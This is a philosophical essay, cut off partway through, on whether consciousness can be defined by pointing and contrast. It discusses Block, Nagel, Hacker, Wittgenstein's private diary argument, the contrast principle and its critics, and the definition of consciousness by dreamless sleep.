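# Whether consciousness can be defined when its absence cannot be described

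## Why consciousness resists definition

Consciousness, in the most general sense, is the experience that people and many animals have of the world and of themselves, such as seeing a street, hearing a door close or feeling a toothache. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about what produces it, what it is for and which creatures have it. They also have trouble defining the word, which should come first. Most attempts either substitute a similar word, such as "awareness" or "experience", or give examples and rely on the reader to infer the meaning.

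People normally learn words from contrasting examples. A child learning the word "heron" needs to be told that a goose isn't one as much as to be shown a heron. The obvious contrast for "consciousness" is unconsciousness, but nobody can say what being unconscious is like. People who have had a general anaesthetic may remember the mask and then the recovery room, but they have nothing to report from the time between. If nobody can describe that half of the contrast, perhaps consciousness cannot be defined by contrast, or perhaps it cannot be defined at all. Whether either conclusion follows depends partly on which of the word's several meanings is intended.

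### What "conscious" can mean

The everyday contrast between conscious and unconscious mostly concerns one sense of the word, wakefulness. A paramedic who asks whether a patient is conscious wants to know whether the patient is awake and responding. According to the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker, in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, "conscious" entered English early in the seventeenth century as a word for sharing knowledge with someone. The use the paramedic relies on is fairly recent, since people could speak of losing and regaining consciousness only from around the middle of the nineteenth century. Wakefulness is not especially hard to define, because anyone at the bedside can see when a patient lacks it. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, call it creature consciousness, because it belongs to the whole creature, and they name sleep,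 anaesthesia and coma as conditions that lack it.

A person can also be conscious *of* something, such as the smell of gas or a guest who has gone quiet. Rosenthal and Weisberg call this transitive consciousness because "conscious of" takes an object. It can occur without conscious experience. In subliminal perception, a person perceives a stimulus, and in that sense is conscious of it, even though the perception itself is unconscious.

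In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a shortened revision of a 1995 paper, the American philosopher Ned Block separates two further senses of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. A mental state is access-conscious when its content is available throughout the mind for reasoning and for rationally controlling action, including speech. Block includes the word "rational" because of blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients seem to have holes in their field of vision. They insist they see nothing there, yet when an experimenter flashes an X or an O in the hole and asks them to guess which it is, they often guess right. The information guides the guess, but the patients cannot freely reason from it, so Block does not count it as access-conscious.

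Block calls consciousness a "mongrel" concept and thinks arguments about it go wrong in the same way as some early work on heat. Experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence used one word for both heat and temperature. When they tested whether each of two heat sources could melt paraffin, source A ranked as hotter, but when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time, source B did. The measurements were sound, but they were of different quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* entry, by contrast, treats having many senses of the word as useful, so long as writers make clear which one they mean. It lists six senses in which a creature can be conscious and six more for mental states, and gives none of them priority.

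The puzzle about definition concerns phenomenal consciousness, called simply "consciousness" from here on. Philosophers usually pick it out with a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 article "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Nagel proposed that a creature has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature. There is presumably something it is like for a bat to find its way by echolocation, though no human can say what. In Nagel's sense, what fast walking is like is how it feels to the walker, not what it resembles, such as running. Block applies the phrase to single states. Hearing a sound from the left and hearing it from the right are both phenomenally conscious, but what it is like to hear each is different.

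Hacker thinks the philosophers' phrase "something it is like" is bad grammar mistaken for a discovery. A teenager asked what it was like to win at Wimbledon might answer "overwhelming". It follows that there was something that winning *was*, namely overwhelming, but not that there was something it was *like*. Hacker adds that most experiences have no felt character at all. Someone asked what it is like to see the buttons on a shirt would just be puzzled. Smelling lilac may also be exactly as pleasant as smelling roses, in which case the experiences differ in which flower is smelled rather than in how they feel.

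The point about grammar may well be right, but a clumsy phrase can still refer to something. Hacker's examples of felt character are all attitudes (pleasant, boring, horrifying), and Block's two sounds could be alike in all of these. Hacker would presumably answer that the sounds differ only in what the listener hears. Block thinks that a difference in what an experience represents often comes with a difference in the experience itself. Rosenthal and Weisberg take a position somewhere between the two. They say that people do use "what it's like" for the character of experience, but that the ordinary idiom gives no reason to think this character can't be explained.

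### Four ways to explain a word

Most explanations of a word use one of four methods. Analysis breaks a concept into simpler ones, as when "widow" is defined as a woman whose spouse has died. A functional definition says what a thing is for, as when a corkscrew is defined as a tool for getting corks out of bottles. A synonym is another word for the same thing, such as "sofa" for "couch". Ostensive definition explains a word by pointing to instances, as the parent did with the heron.

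One argument is that consciousness cannot be analysed because it has no simpler ingredients. In *Lectures on Metaphysics* (1859), the Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton held that consciousness "is not composed of parts, either similar or dissimilar" and varies only in intensity. A textbook definition also places the thing defined in a wider class, as a widow is defined as a kind of woman. Hamilton could find no wider class for consciousness, which he thought included all knowing, feeling and wanting.

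Rosenthal and Weisberg do not accept that the search for an analysis is hopeless. They describe the one that higher-order theories start from, which holds that a conscious state is a mental state one is aware of being in. It is based on the ordinary observation that nobody is aware of being in a mental state that is not conscious. The definition would be circular if "aware" meant "consciously aware", so supporters explain awareness through mental processes that do not presuppose consciousness. A philosopher who shares Block's outlook will reply that the definition leaves out the experience, and the two sides will again disagree about what the word "consciousness" was meant to refer to.

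Access-consciousness is easy to define functionally, because Block's account of it is already a functional definition. Phenomenal consciousness is harder to define this way, because researchers disagree about its function. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), Eric Schwitzgebel compares it with the heart. Everyone accepts that hearts pump blood, but researchers dispute what consciousness causes and whether it causes anything, so a functional definition would assume an answer to a question it ought to leave open. A definition shouldn't rule out a functional account either. Block assumes that no functional account of phenomenal consciousness is correct, but Rosenthal and Weisberg object to building any such assumption into the concept, because the definition would then decide in advance whether science could explain phenomenal consciousness.

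Consciousness has many synonyms, such as "experience", "the stream of consciousness" and "qualia" (the felt characters of experiences, such as how blue looks), but they help only someone who already knows the thing under another name. Hamilton made this complaint about Thomas Brown, an earlier Scottish philosopher who had defined consciousness as a feeling. Hamilton objected, in effect, that a feeling can only be something of which we are conscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg describe such definitions as a "closed circle of terms". Schwitzgebel adds that any dispute over whether "phenomenal consciousness" carries contested theoretical assumptions recurs for each closely related term.

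### Only pointing is left

Block writes that phenomenal consciousness cannot be defined "in any remotely non-circular way" and that "really all one can do is point to the phenomenon." Block does not find this embarrassing, because philosophers have such a poor record with reductive definitions, which explain a thing in terms of something more basic, that nobody should expect one for anything. Still, Block grants that consciousness is in some respects harder to define than most things, for which one can do a little more than point.

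Block conveys what he means by consciousness through rough synonyms, examples (seeing, hearing, tasting, being in pain), and a gap in a theory. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that brain cells in the sensory areas firing in step, 35 to 75 times a second, are the basis of consciousness. Block observes that even if they were right, nobody could say why this rhythm should go with one experience rather than another, or with any experience at all. He uses "consciousness" to mean what the theory leaves unexplained. This method works only for readers who feel the gap, and Block concedes that the gap may be a contingent feature of consciousness, one that it might not have had.

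The same admission appears much earlier. Hamilton's lectures quote Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wrote that consciousness "cannot be logically defined". Hamilton attacks Reid's account of consciousness at length but agrees with him on this. Descartes, whom Hacker quotes, thought it pointless to define whiteness for someone totally blind. He held that a person need only see white to know what it is, and need only doubt and think to know what doubt and thought are. These older writers' notions differ somewhat from Nagel's. For Reid and Hamilton, consciousness is a mind's knowledge of its own operations, which is closer to what Rosenthal and Weisberg call awareness of one's own states. These writers are evidence that consciousness has long been hard to define, but weaker evidence that the difficulty they found is exactly the one Block describes.

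Pointing to consciousness can also go wrong. Block's example is the philosopher John Searle's definition of consciousness as the states of awareness that begin when a person wakes in the morning and continue until the person falls into dreamless sleep, goes into a coma or dies. Block objects that this picks out too much. Someone who goes into a coma loses wakefulness, access to information and experience all at once, so a learner can't tell from the contrast which of them the word names. Anyone who explains consciousness by contrast therefore has to choose the contrast carefully, even before asking whether the absence of consciousness can be described.

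### The argument in steps

The case against defining consciousness draws on several of these writers, and none of them states the whole of it:

1. People can explain the word "consciousness" only by pointing to instances.
2. Pointing gives a word a meaning only by contrast with something the word does not apply to.
3. For "consciousness", the contrasting case would have to be the absence of consciousness.
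4. Nobody can describe the absence of consciousness.
5. So pointing cannot give "consciousness" a meaning, and the word has no definition.

Step 1 combines Block's admission with the failure of the other three methods. Anyone who accepts the higher-order analysis, or a functional one, will reject this step.

Step 2 applies to consciousness a general claim about language, the contrast principle, which holds that a word has meaning only if there is, or could be, something it does not apply to. Hamilton gives a version of it for knowledge, on which we know what is tall only by knowing what is short, and virtue only by knowing vice. Velmans (2009), in *How to define consciousness*, asks that definitions be broad enough to include every conscious state and narrow enough to exclude whatever is not conscious, which presupposes that something is not. Rosenthal and Weisberg report that until late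 in the nineteenth century writers seldom called mental states conscious or unconscious, because nearly everyone believed that all mental states were conscious and the label therefore distinguished nothing. Yet when Descartes asserted that no one can have a thought without being aware of it, people understood him well enough to argue. So a word seems not to need an actual contrasting case to have meaning, and a merely possible one may be enough.

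Step 3 looks like common sense, and reference works have relied on it. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* of 1908 (reproduced on the website New Advent) says that consciousness cannot strictly be defined, and that the best way to indicate its meaning is to contrast conscious life with a swoon or deep, dreamless sleep. Its author accepts something like steps 1 and 3 but does not see step 4 as an obstacle. Searle's definition relies on much the same contrast.

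Step 4 is persuasive because of Nagel's phrase. If being conscious means that there is something it is like, then being unconscious means that there is nothing it is like, and a request to describe what it is like has no true answer beyond "nothing". That answer is complete, just as "nothing" is a complete answer when someone asks what is in an empty drawer. The taste of a mango is different, because there is something to describe but words are inadequate. So step 4 is true on one reading, but it may only state an ordinary fact about absences.

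### Two conclusions and two kinds of absence

Step 5 combines two conclusions. The first, that consciousness has only an ostensive definition, follows from Step 1 alone, and Block accepts it without concern. Consciousness would then be like whiteness in Descartes's example, which people discuss without difficulty although nobody can define it for the blind. The second, that consciousness has no definition of any kind, is far more damaging. If it were true, people who argue over whether a newborn baby or a fish is conscious might not be arguing about anything in particular. This conclusion requires all the steps, plus an unstated premise that a contrasting case is useless for teaching a word unless somebody can describe it.

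The answer then depends on what it means to describe the absence of consciousness, which can be of two kinds. Absence from the inside is a lack of consciousness as something the subject might undergo, remember or imagine. Absence from the outside is a lack of consciousness that someone infers, either in another thing or in themselves at another time. For example, a doctor infers it in a patient under deep anaesthesia, and the patient may later infer it about the missing hour. Nobody can describe the first kind, but people often describe the second by saying which thing lacks consciousness, when, and on what evidence.

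Even in blindsight, patients cannot tell from their own experience that visual processing is happening without visual experience. They are awake and can report that they find no visual experience in the blind region, but they have to learn from the experimenter's test results that the brain is still processing an X shown there.

The argument requires the contrast to be absence described from the inside. If absence described from the outside can serve as the contrast, step 4 is false and the conclusion does not follow. It is not obvious why it could not, since people understand "visible" without ever having seen an invisible thing.

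A defender of the argument can reply that the child at the river can see that the goose is not a heron, but nobody can see that a stone has no experiences. The learner has to be told, and can understand this only by already knowing what the stone is supposed to lack. On this view, the contrast with the stone depends on the word it was supposed to explain. The reply has some weight, more than the comparisons with the drawer and the invisible object suggest, because those involve things a person can check by looking. But it shows only that the negative case cannot teach the word on its own. The negative case may still add something once a person has experiences of their own to start from.

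Different cases bear on different steps. The example of a diary in which someone keeps a sign for a private sensation bears on step 2, because it raises the question of whether pointing inward can fix a meaning at all. Dreamless sleep is the standard candidate for the contrast in step 3, and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi defines consciousness as what disappears in it. Schwitzgebel's definition, which lists positive and negative examples, would avoid step 3 by finding contrasts short of total unconsciousness. The question of how a sleeper can know afterwards that she was unconscious bears on step 4, as do the cases of stones, one's own death and zombies, which are imagined physical duplicates of people that have no experience. The colour cases bear on step 1. If someone who has never seen blue could learn how it looks from words or from a complete account of the brain, then pointing would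 not be the only way to learn what an experience is like.

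## Naming a sensation in a private diary

Step 2 of the argument holds that pointing gives a word meaning only by contrast. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work is largely about how words get their meanings, argued that pointing settles what a word means only if a good deal else is already in place. That background may be missing when someone points inward, at a sensation. If he was right, defining "consciousness" by pointing inward runs into difficulty even before anyone asks for a contrast.

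### Two nuts and a pencil

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone who defines the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'." He calls the definition perfectly exact, but a learner who does not know that the speaker means a number may take "two" as the name of that group of nuts. In notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, now online at the Wittgenstein Project, someone points at a pencil and says "this is tove". The same gesture could define "tove" as pencil, round, wooden, hard or one.

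People usually overcome this problem. If the learner already knows what sort of word to expect, "that *number* is called 'two'" is unlikely to be misunderstood. Otherwise, later use exposes any mistake. A child who refuses to call two spoons "two" evidently thinks the word applies only to nuts, and an adult can correct this.

Wittgenstein also asks whether someone could define "red" by pointing to something that is not red. He compares this to explaining "modest" to a person with weak English by pointing at an arrogant man and saying that he is not modest. The explanation is easy to misunderstand, but Wittgenstein does not consider this an objection, because the same is true of any definition. A negative example is a legitimate way to explain a word, though it helps little when the learner has no other information.

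### The diary

Wittgenstein uses "private language" to mean a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could ever learn it. A secret code does not qualify. Law's *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* gives the example of Samuel Pepys's diary, whose meanings were private only until other people worked them out.

A person can seem able to start a private language just by feeling an itch and naming it, with the itch itself then determining when the name applies. Hacker finds this view in John Locke, who thought that the mind stores bare appearances with names attached and uses them as patterns for sorting later ones.

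Wittgenstein tests the picture with a diary. The diarist writes "S" in a calendar on every day she has a certain sensation. She cannot define "S" in words, because then other people could understand it, so she concentrates on the sensation as she writes the sign. This defines "S" only if it enables her to remember the connection between the sign and the sensation correctly in the future.

Suppose the sensation first comes on a Monday, and on Thursday she writes "S" again. What does "S" mean on Thursday? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* sets out two answers that Wittgenstein considers. The first is that she might mean the sort of sensation she is having now. Thursday's entry then cannot be false, because the sensation that makes it true also supplies its meaning. It is as if someone said a table was exactly one glorp long and, when asked how long a glorp was, pointed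 to the table. Wittgenstein comments that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that it then makes no sense to talk about "right".

Or she might mean the sensation she named on Monday. Thursday's entry could then be wrong, but only if Monday's ceremony settled what "S" named. Perhaps Monday's sensation was a faint prickling in the left arm that came on after lunch, and Thursday's is a strong prickling in the right arm before breakfast. (This description already gives her more than she is entitled to, since "prickling" and "arm" belong to a public language.) Whether the two are the same sensation depends on which of these features count, and nothing she did on Monday decided that. If they seem to her on Thursday to match, that is only another impression, and she has nothing to check it against. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make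 sure that the news in it is true.

Wittgenstein then supposes the diarist discovers that whenever she writes "S", a manometer shows that her blood pressure has risen. "S" now has a use, because she can tell without the instrument that her blood pressure has risen. But "S" has come to mean something like "the feeling I get when my blood pressure rises", which anyone can understand, and it no longer matters whether the feeling is "really" the same each time.

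Scholars dispute almost every step of this argument. In a 1982 book, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that the problem affects all language. On his account, nothing in a person's past makes it a fact that she meant addition by "plus", rather than some other function that gives the same answer for every sum she has done so far. She counts as meaning addition because a community accepts how she uses the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke misreads Wittgenstein. But if Kripke's argument is sound, the meaning of "consciousness" is no less secure than that of "plus", as long as people can check one another's use of it.

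### The beetle in the box

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. People might then all have different things in their boxes, the thing might keep changing, or a box might be empty. If these people still had a use for the word "beetle", it would not be as the name of what was in the box, which would be irrelevant to how they used the word.

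Wittgenstein criticizes the idea that a sensation is a hidden object and the word for it a label, but he does not deny that people have sensations. Ordinary words for pain avoid the difficulty because people in pain wince, limp and ask for help, and children learn the words in these situations.

"Consciousness" may escape this problem too, depending on who is using the word. Someone who thinks conscious creatures generally behave differently from unconscious things can say that the word has public criteria, much as "pain" does. Wittgenstein's beetle in a box is more troubling for a philosopher who holds that a zombie could behave exactly as a person does. On that view, behaviour cannot show whether the box is full or empty, and it becomes hard to say what the public word has to do with the contents.

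### From "S" to consciousness

Suppose the diarist now writes "C" whenever she is conscious. The diary for "S" has blank days, which show when she did not have the sensation. She could not have noticed a blank in the diary for "C" at the time, because whenever she checks whether she is conscious, she is.

The fact that a person cannot misapply "C" to herself in the present does not by itself make it meaningless. "I am here now" is also true whenever anyone says it, and everybody understands it. Hacker argues that where doubt makes no sense, certainty makes no sense either, so someone in severe pain neither knows nor fails to know that she is in pain. The same reasoning would apply to being conscious. Yet Hacker does not think that "I am in pain" is empty, since people who have learned the language can say it and others treat a sincere statement as evidence.

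The more serious problem for "C" is the one in the example of the nuts. The diarist can attend to a toothache, then to the blue of a curtain, then to a tune, and say each time "that's C". All these experiences are conscious, but they are also all hers, all present, and all things she is attending to. No inner sample can separate these features, because every sample has all of them, so "C" might mean "mine", "now" or "noticed". "C" is worse off than "S" in this respect, because she could at least compare the prickling she called "S" with an itch and a cramp that she did not.

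In another respect, "C" is better off than "S". Nothing had settled how similar Thursday's sensation had to be to Monday's to count as "S". That question hardly arises for "C", which covers experiences however little they resemble one another. The diarist can also fill in the diary afterwards. After an operation, she can write "no C from two until three" because the surgeon told her so, which gives the sign a use that goes beyond how things seem to her at the moment.

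Real people who try to define consciousness by attending to their own minds also have a resource that Wittgenstein denied the diarist, a language in which "seems", "hurts" and "asleep" already have settled uses. Block relies on that language when he offers synonyms and examples for consciousness. If Wittgenstein's argument succeeds, it shows that attention to one's own mind cannot give "consciousness" a meaning by itself, but it does not show that attention contributes nothing.

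### In defence of pointing inward

Some philosophers have long replied that the diarist needs less help than this, because memory deserves as much trust here as elsewhere. People remember what "vermilion" means without consulting a paint chart, and if the mere possibility of misremembering ruined "S", it would ruin every word. Wittgenstein's defenders used to answer that other people can correct a faulty memory of a public thing, but nobody can correct the diarist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this exchange as beside the point. A memory can be inaccurate, but it has to be a memory of something definite, and the question is whether Monday's ceremony gave her anything definite to remember.

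This is a better reading of Wittgenstein, but perhaps something definite did happen on Monday, because minds sort sensations into kinds before they have words for them. A dog that falls ill after eating a strange food will often avoid the taste afterwards, though nobody has taught it what counts as the same taste. The diarist's "S" could refer to a grouping of this kind.

Philosophers who believe in phenomenal concepts hold something similar. A phenomenal concept is a way of thinking about an experience that a person gets by having the experience and being able to recognise it again, as someone who has tasted durian can afterwards think "that taste". Brian Loar and David Papineau have defended versions of the idea, mainly as an answer to the explanatory gap. A follower of Wittgenstein will object that a tendency to react in the same way only determines what the diarist will write, not what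 she *ought* to write. If she writes "S" for a slightly different sensation, her tendency doesn't settle whether she has made a mistake or "S" covered that sensation all along. The defender therefore needs an account of error, perhaps that she was tired and grouped the sensations differently from how she normally would. Such an account looks possible, but it appeals to facts about her that other people could discover, so "S" would no longer be private in Wittgenstein's sense, though someone who only wants to define consciousness doesn't need it to be.

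The most ambitious reply appeals to acquaintance, meaning direct awareness of a thing without inference. Bertrand Russell held, in lectures published in 1918, that a person needs only acquaintance with a particular thing to understand its name completely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein probably had these lectures in mind. But Russell's examples of such names are uses of "this" for whatever is before the mind, and he admitted that such a name "seldom means the same thing two moments running". The diarist needs a word she can use again on Thursday. She may know through acquaintance which sensation she is having without knowing what else is of the same kind. A modern defender can say that she is acquainted with the quality itself, which can recur, but must then explain how alike two sensations must be to share that quality. This is close to the original question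 of whether Monday's and Thursday's sensations are of the same kind.

The diary argument may also prove too much. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, concludes that it is not cogent, and finds support in languages that are private only by accident. The usual example is a Robinson Crusoe, alone from birth, who invents a language for himself. An argument that ruled out Crusoe would look suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the diary argument does not rule him out, because he lives among trees and goats whose nature does not depend on his impressions, so he can establish a sign and later get it wrong. If that is correct, the diarist lacks something independent of her impressions to be wrong about, and she would not need other people to have it.

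### The contrast principle and its critics

The diarist could not tell "conscious" from "mine" or "now" by looking at further samples. A contrasting case might have helped her, and several mid-twentieth-century philosophers thought that meaning always required one. Most belonged to what became known as ordinary-language philosophy, which treated many philosophical problems as the result of using words outside their normal uses. Baker (1969), in *Universal and Exclusive Terms*, lists "excluded opposites", "polar opposites" and "non-vacuous contrasts" among the names for this contrast principle.

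In 1942, Norman Malcolm gave an early version of the argument that a word needs a contrast to be useful. If a philosopher says that all words are really vague, "vague" no longer contrasts with "clear", and people would drop it as useless. Gilbert Ryle applied similar reasoning in 1954 to the sceptic who says that the senses always deceive us. Counterfeiters in a country without coins would have nothing to copy, so not every coin can be counterfeit, and likewise not every perception can be a mistake. An ordinary-language philosopher might similarly argue that if everything a person ever encounters is conscious, the word "conscious" is useless to her.

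Critics soon found weaknesses in the principle. Ernest Gellner, in *Words and Things* (1959), called it the Contrast Theory of Meaning and applied it to itself. He argued that if every term needs a contrast, so does "contrast", and some language must then do without one. The objection is neat but not very damaging. In *The 'Contrast Theory of Meaning'* (2024), a post on a philosophy forum, a writer using the name cherryorchard replies that a theory of how words work requires only that some things are not words, just as the statement that cars carry people does not require a car that carries nobody.

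Gellner's other objections are better. He thought that a contrast often hides an assumption worth denying. The contrast between good and bad witches, for example, assumes that there are witches. He also thought that people can start with a concept that has no contrast and create one by refining the concept. The history of "conscious" fits this rather well, since the idea of an unconscious mental state came from thinking further about a word that had lacked that contrast.

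Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, made the most detailed case against the principle. In a world where every surface is either flat or concave, Malcolm's view implies that the inhabitants could have no word for concave surfaces, since they have no convex ones. Grant points out that they could contrast "concave" with "flat" and apply it to exactly the surfaces that English speakers call concave. A word's use must differ from the use of other words, but the word doesn't need a particular opposite. "Conscious" therefore need not be contrasted with total unconsciousness. It might be meaningful because its use differs from that of "awake" or "attentive".

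Grant also imagines that art historians discover that Vermeer painted none of the pictures attributed to him. "All the Vermeers are false" would then be true and intelligible, though there would be no genuine Vermeer to compare them with. Grant explains that "genuine" and "false" keep their meaning because we also apply them to other things, such as banknotes and antiques. It is not clear that the same explanation works for "conscious". Its other uses concern wakefulness or being aware of something, and a contrast taken from them might give the word the wrong meaning.

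John Passmore devoted a chapter of *Philosophical Reasoning* (1961) to the principle. Baker names Passmore and Grant as its notable critics and thinks they are largely correct, though too informal. *Excluded-Opposite Arguments* (1981), a doctoral dissertation, is less favourable to them. It separates two versions of the principle. The strong version requires the opposite to apply to something that exists, as when Ryle insists that counterfeit coins require genuine ones. The weak version requires only that the opposite could apply to something. The dissertation argues that Grant and Passmore confused the two and attacked mainly the strong version, and that Passmore's single criticism of the weak version fails.

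The strong version is easier to refute. Ryle asked what counterfeit coins would be counterfeits *of* if every coin were counterfeit. They could be counterfeits of coins that a government announced but never minted, or of real coins that the forgers later melted down.

### "Exists" and "identical with itself"

Some words seem to refute even the weak version. People understand "identical with itself" well enough to see that it applies to everything and could not fail to. "Exists" also applies to everything, at least in the sense that nobody will ever find an object that doesn't exist.

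A supporter of the weak version can explain both. "Identical with itself" is a compound, and "identical with" has contrasts, since Venus is identical with the evening star but not with Mars. Someone who has learned "identical with" and "itself" can combine them without ever meeting an exception. "Exists" has no contrast among objects, but it has one among descriptions. "Horses exist" is true, while "unicorns exist" is false because nothing fits the description. So neither example shows that a meaning can arise with no contrast anywhere.

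Expressions like "exists" and "identical with itself" can apply to everything without losing their meaning, which Malcolm did not allow. But nobody learns "exists" from a parent who points at a chair and says "that exists". A child taught that way would take the word to mean "chair", or "brown", or "there". A word that people learn by pointing seems to need samples it doesn't apply to, or some other help that does the same job. If "consciousness" has no simpler parts, as Hamilton thought, it cannot get its meaning from them, as "identical with itself" does.

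Grant gives an example based on a suggestion by J. L. Ackrill. A child grows up in a room that contains only red and blue objects and learns the words "red" and "blue". When the child leaves the room and sees something yellow, they will call it blue if they took "blue" to mean only "not red", but will have no word for it if they learned to discriminate the colours. Nobody can tell which the child learned while they stay in the room. Someone who has only ever had conscious experiences to attend to is like a child in a room with just one colour, where it would be even harder to tell what the child means by a colour word.

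### Actual, conceivable and experienced contrasts

Much depends, then, on what sort of contrast the child in the one-colour room would need. Singer's *The Polarity Fallacy* distinguishes three kinds of polarity. Two terms are conceptually polar if neither has a meaning unless the other does. They are existentially polar if an instance of one cannot exist unless an instance of the other does, as with north and south. They are epistemically polar if nobody can pick out an instance of one without reference to the other. The fallacy is to infer existential polarity from conceptual polarity, as people do when they say that good could not exist without evil. Children get the idea of the bogeyman without ever meeting him, and people can likewise have the idea of evil without there being any.

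Singer also describes a world where it is always light everywhere. Its inhabitants might never notice the light, because they have no darkness to compare it with. That would show at most that light and darkness are epistemically polar, since the light would exist even if nobody noticed it.

These distinctions separate three things that the contrast principle could require of "consciousness". One is an *actual* contrast, something that really isn't conscious. Most people think the world is full of such things, such as stones. A panpsychist, who holds that experience is present throughout nature, disagrees, but we can understand that dispute without settling it. Grant conceded that "Everything is material" is meaningless in the ordinary sense of "material", because nothing remains for it to contrast with. Baker rejects this concession and seems right to do so, because if "Everything is conscious"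 were meaningless, its opponents would have nothing to deny.

Someone might also demand a *conceivable* contrast. This demand is easy to meet too, because anyone who can think of a stone as having no experiences has conceived of one. It is impossible to imagine that absence from the inside, but conceiving of it doesn't require this.

Nobody can supply an experienced contrast for consciousness, meaning an absence of it that they have undergone and can compare with its presence. This is the only requirement that consciousness clearly fails, so the argument against defining it must assume that every word learned by pointing needs an experienced contrast. That assumption has some appeal for words like "sweet", since a person who had tasted only sweet things might not distinguish sweetness from taste in general.

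But the word "unconscious", as psychologists came to apply it to mental states, counts against the principle. Nobody had experienced an unconscious perception as unconscious. People inferred such states from what others did, as researchers now infer unseen vision from the guesses of blindsight patients. That inference was enough to separate "conscious" from "mental", though the two words had until then applied to the same examples. Similarly, a physicist in the lit world might work out what darkness would be before any lamp went out. An inferred contrast can evidently do some of what an experienced one would to give a word its meaning.

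### Hacker on being a bat

Hacker's objection to "what it is like" also depends on contrast. "What is it like for a woman to be a soldier?" makes sense, he says, because it contrasts women with men, and being a soldier with being something else. "What is it like for a bat to be a bat?" has neither contrast, because only a bat can be a bat, and a bat cannot be anything else. Hacker holds that even Odysseus's companions ceased to exist when Circe turned them into pigs. On his view, Nagel's question is therefore nonsense unless it merely asks what a bat's life is like, which any zoologist who studies bats can answer.

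The objection seems to confuse redundancy with nonsense. Hacker says that "for a doctor" adds nothing to "What is it like to be a doctor?", but a redundant phrase does not make a question meaningless. The objection also claims that "What is it like to be a bat?" is unclear because bats have no alternative to being bats. Yet twins cannot stop being twins, and nobody can become one, and "What is it like to be a twin?" is still an ordinary question. Hacker could answer that a twin might have been born alone, whereas a bat could never have been anything but a bat. The meaning of the question about bats would then depend on a disputed claim about whether an animal could have belonged to another species, and it is strange to have to settle that before we can understand the question.

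Even if Hacker were right about the phrase "what it is like", Nagel's distinction between things that have experiences and things that don't would survive. Hacker grants that nobody can ask a brick what it is like for it to fill a hole in a wall, because only sentient creatures have experiences. A defender of Nagel could drop the phrase and say that bats have experiences and bricks do not, but would then be back to defining consciousness by a synonym.

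## Defining consciousness as what disappears in dreamless sleep

The most common definition of consciousness by contrast relies on sleep, because everybody falls asleep, even though nobody can experience an absence of consciousness. In 2008 Giulio Tononi described consciousness as something familiar to everyone, which "vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep" and comes back when we wake or dream. Searle had published a similar definition in 1992, and the American psychologist George Trumbull Ladd explained the word in much the same way in the 1890s. Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016), in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?*, call the assumption behind such definitions the default view. On this view, sleeping people have experiences only when they dream.

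The definition has the advantage of needing no technical terms, and it contrasts two states that the same person can be in on a single night. Tononi's mention of dreaming also partly answers Block's objection to Searle, that a person who falls into a coma loses several things at once. Dreaming and dreamless sleepers are both asleep, so wakefulness cannot be what distinguishes them. The contrast still doesn't isolate experience perfectly, because dreamers can often describe a dream when they wake, so they also differ from dreamless sleepers in what they can report.

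### What "dreamless" means

The word "dreamless" can mean having no experience at all. Consciousness is then defined as what a sleeper lacks when she has no experiences, which is true but helps only someone who already understands "experience". "Dreamless" can also mean without dreams as people ordinarily think of them. The definition is then informative to a learner, but it may be false, because a sleeper could have experiences that are not dreams.

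Windt and colleagues argue that people probably do have experiences in dreamless sleep. They restrict dreaming to immersive hallucination, in which the sleeper seems to be present in a world, so they count three other kinds of experience as dreamless. Sleepers have isolated images and thoughts with no scene around them, especially as they fall asleep. Some may feel a real sensation, such as a pain in the leg, without a dream forming around it. Some may have a bare awareness with no images or thoughts, though Windt and colleagues say this possibility still needs rigorous evidence. They also accept borderline cases, such as a sleeper who feels a real pain in an imaginary setting.

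They consider it an open empirical question whether sleep includes periods of unconsciousness. They think only that the stages researchers now call dreamless probably do not always involve a loss of consciousness.

The claim that some dreamless sleep is conscious is a problem for the definition even if the claim is false. If "consciousness" meant what vanishes in dreamless sleep, the claim would contradict itself, as "some widows have never married" does. Yet sleep researchers understand it and design experiments to test it, so they must be getting the meaning of "conscious" from something other than this definition.

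A supporter of Tononi can answer that a bad example may still teach a word. Many people first learned about gravity as the thing missing on a space station, although gravity there is about nine-tenths as strong as on the ground, and astronauts float because they and the station are falling together. The explanation still worked because these people had already dropped cups and climbed stairs, and only needed help recognizing what the word referred to. Dreamless sleep may help people learn the word "consciousness" in the same way, but then they learn its meaning mostly from their own experiences.

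Even a nudge works better if it points the right way, so it matters how much of dreamless sleep really is without experience.

### Waking people up to ask

Researchers usually have to wake sleepers to learn what they were experiencing. In a serial awakening study, they record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), wake the sleeper several times a night, and immediately ask what was going through the sleeper's mind. The recordings also show the stage of sleep. In REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements, brain activity resembles that of waking. Non-REM sleep runs from N1, as the sleeper falls asleep, through N2, which takes up about half the night, to N3, the deep sleep in which large slow waves cross the brain.

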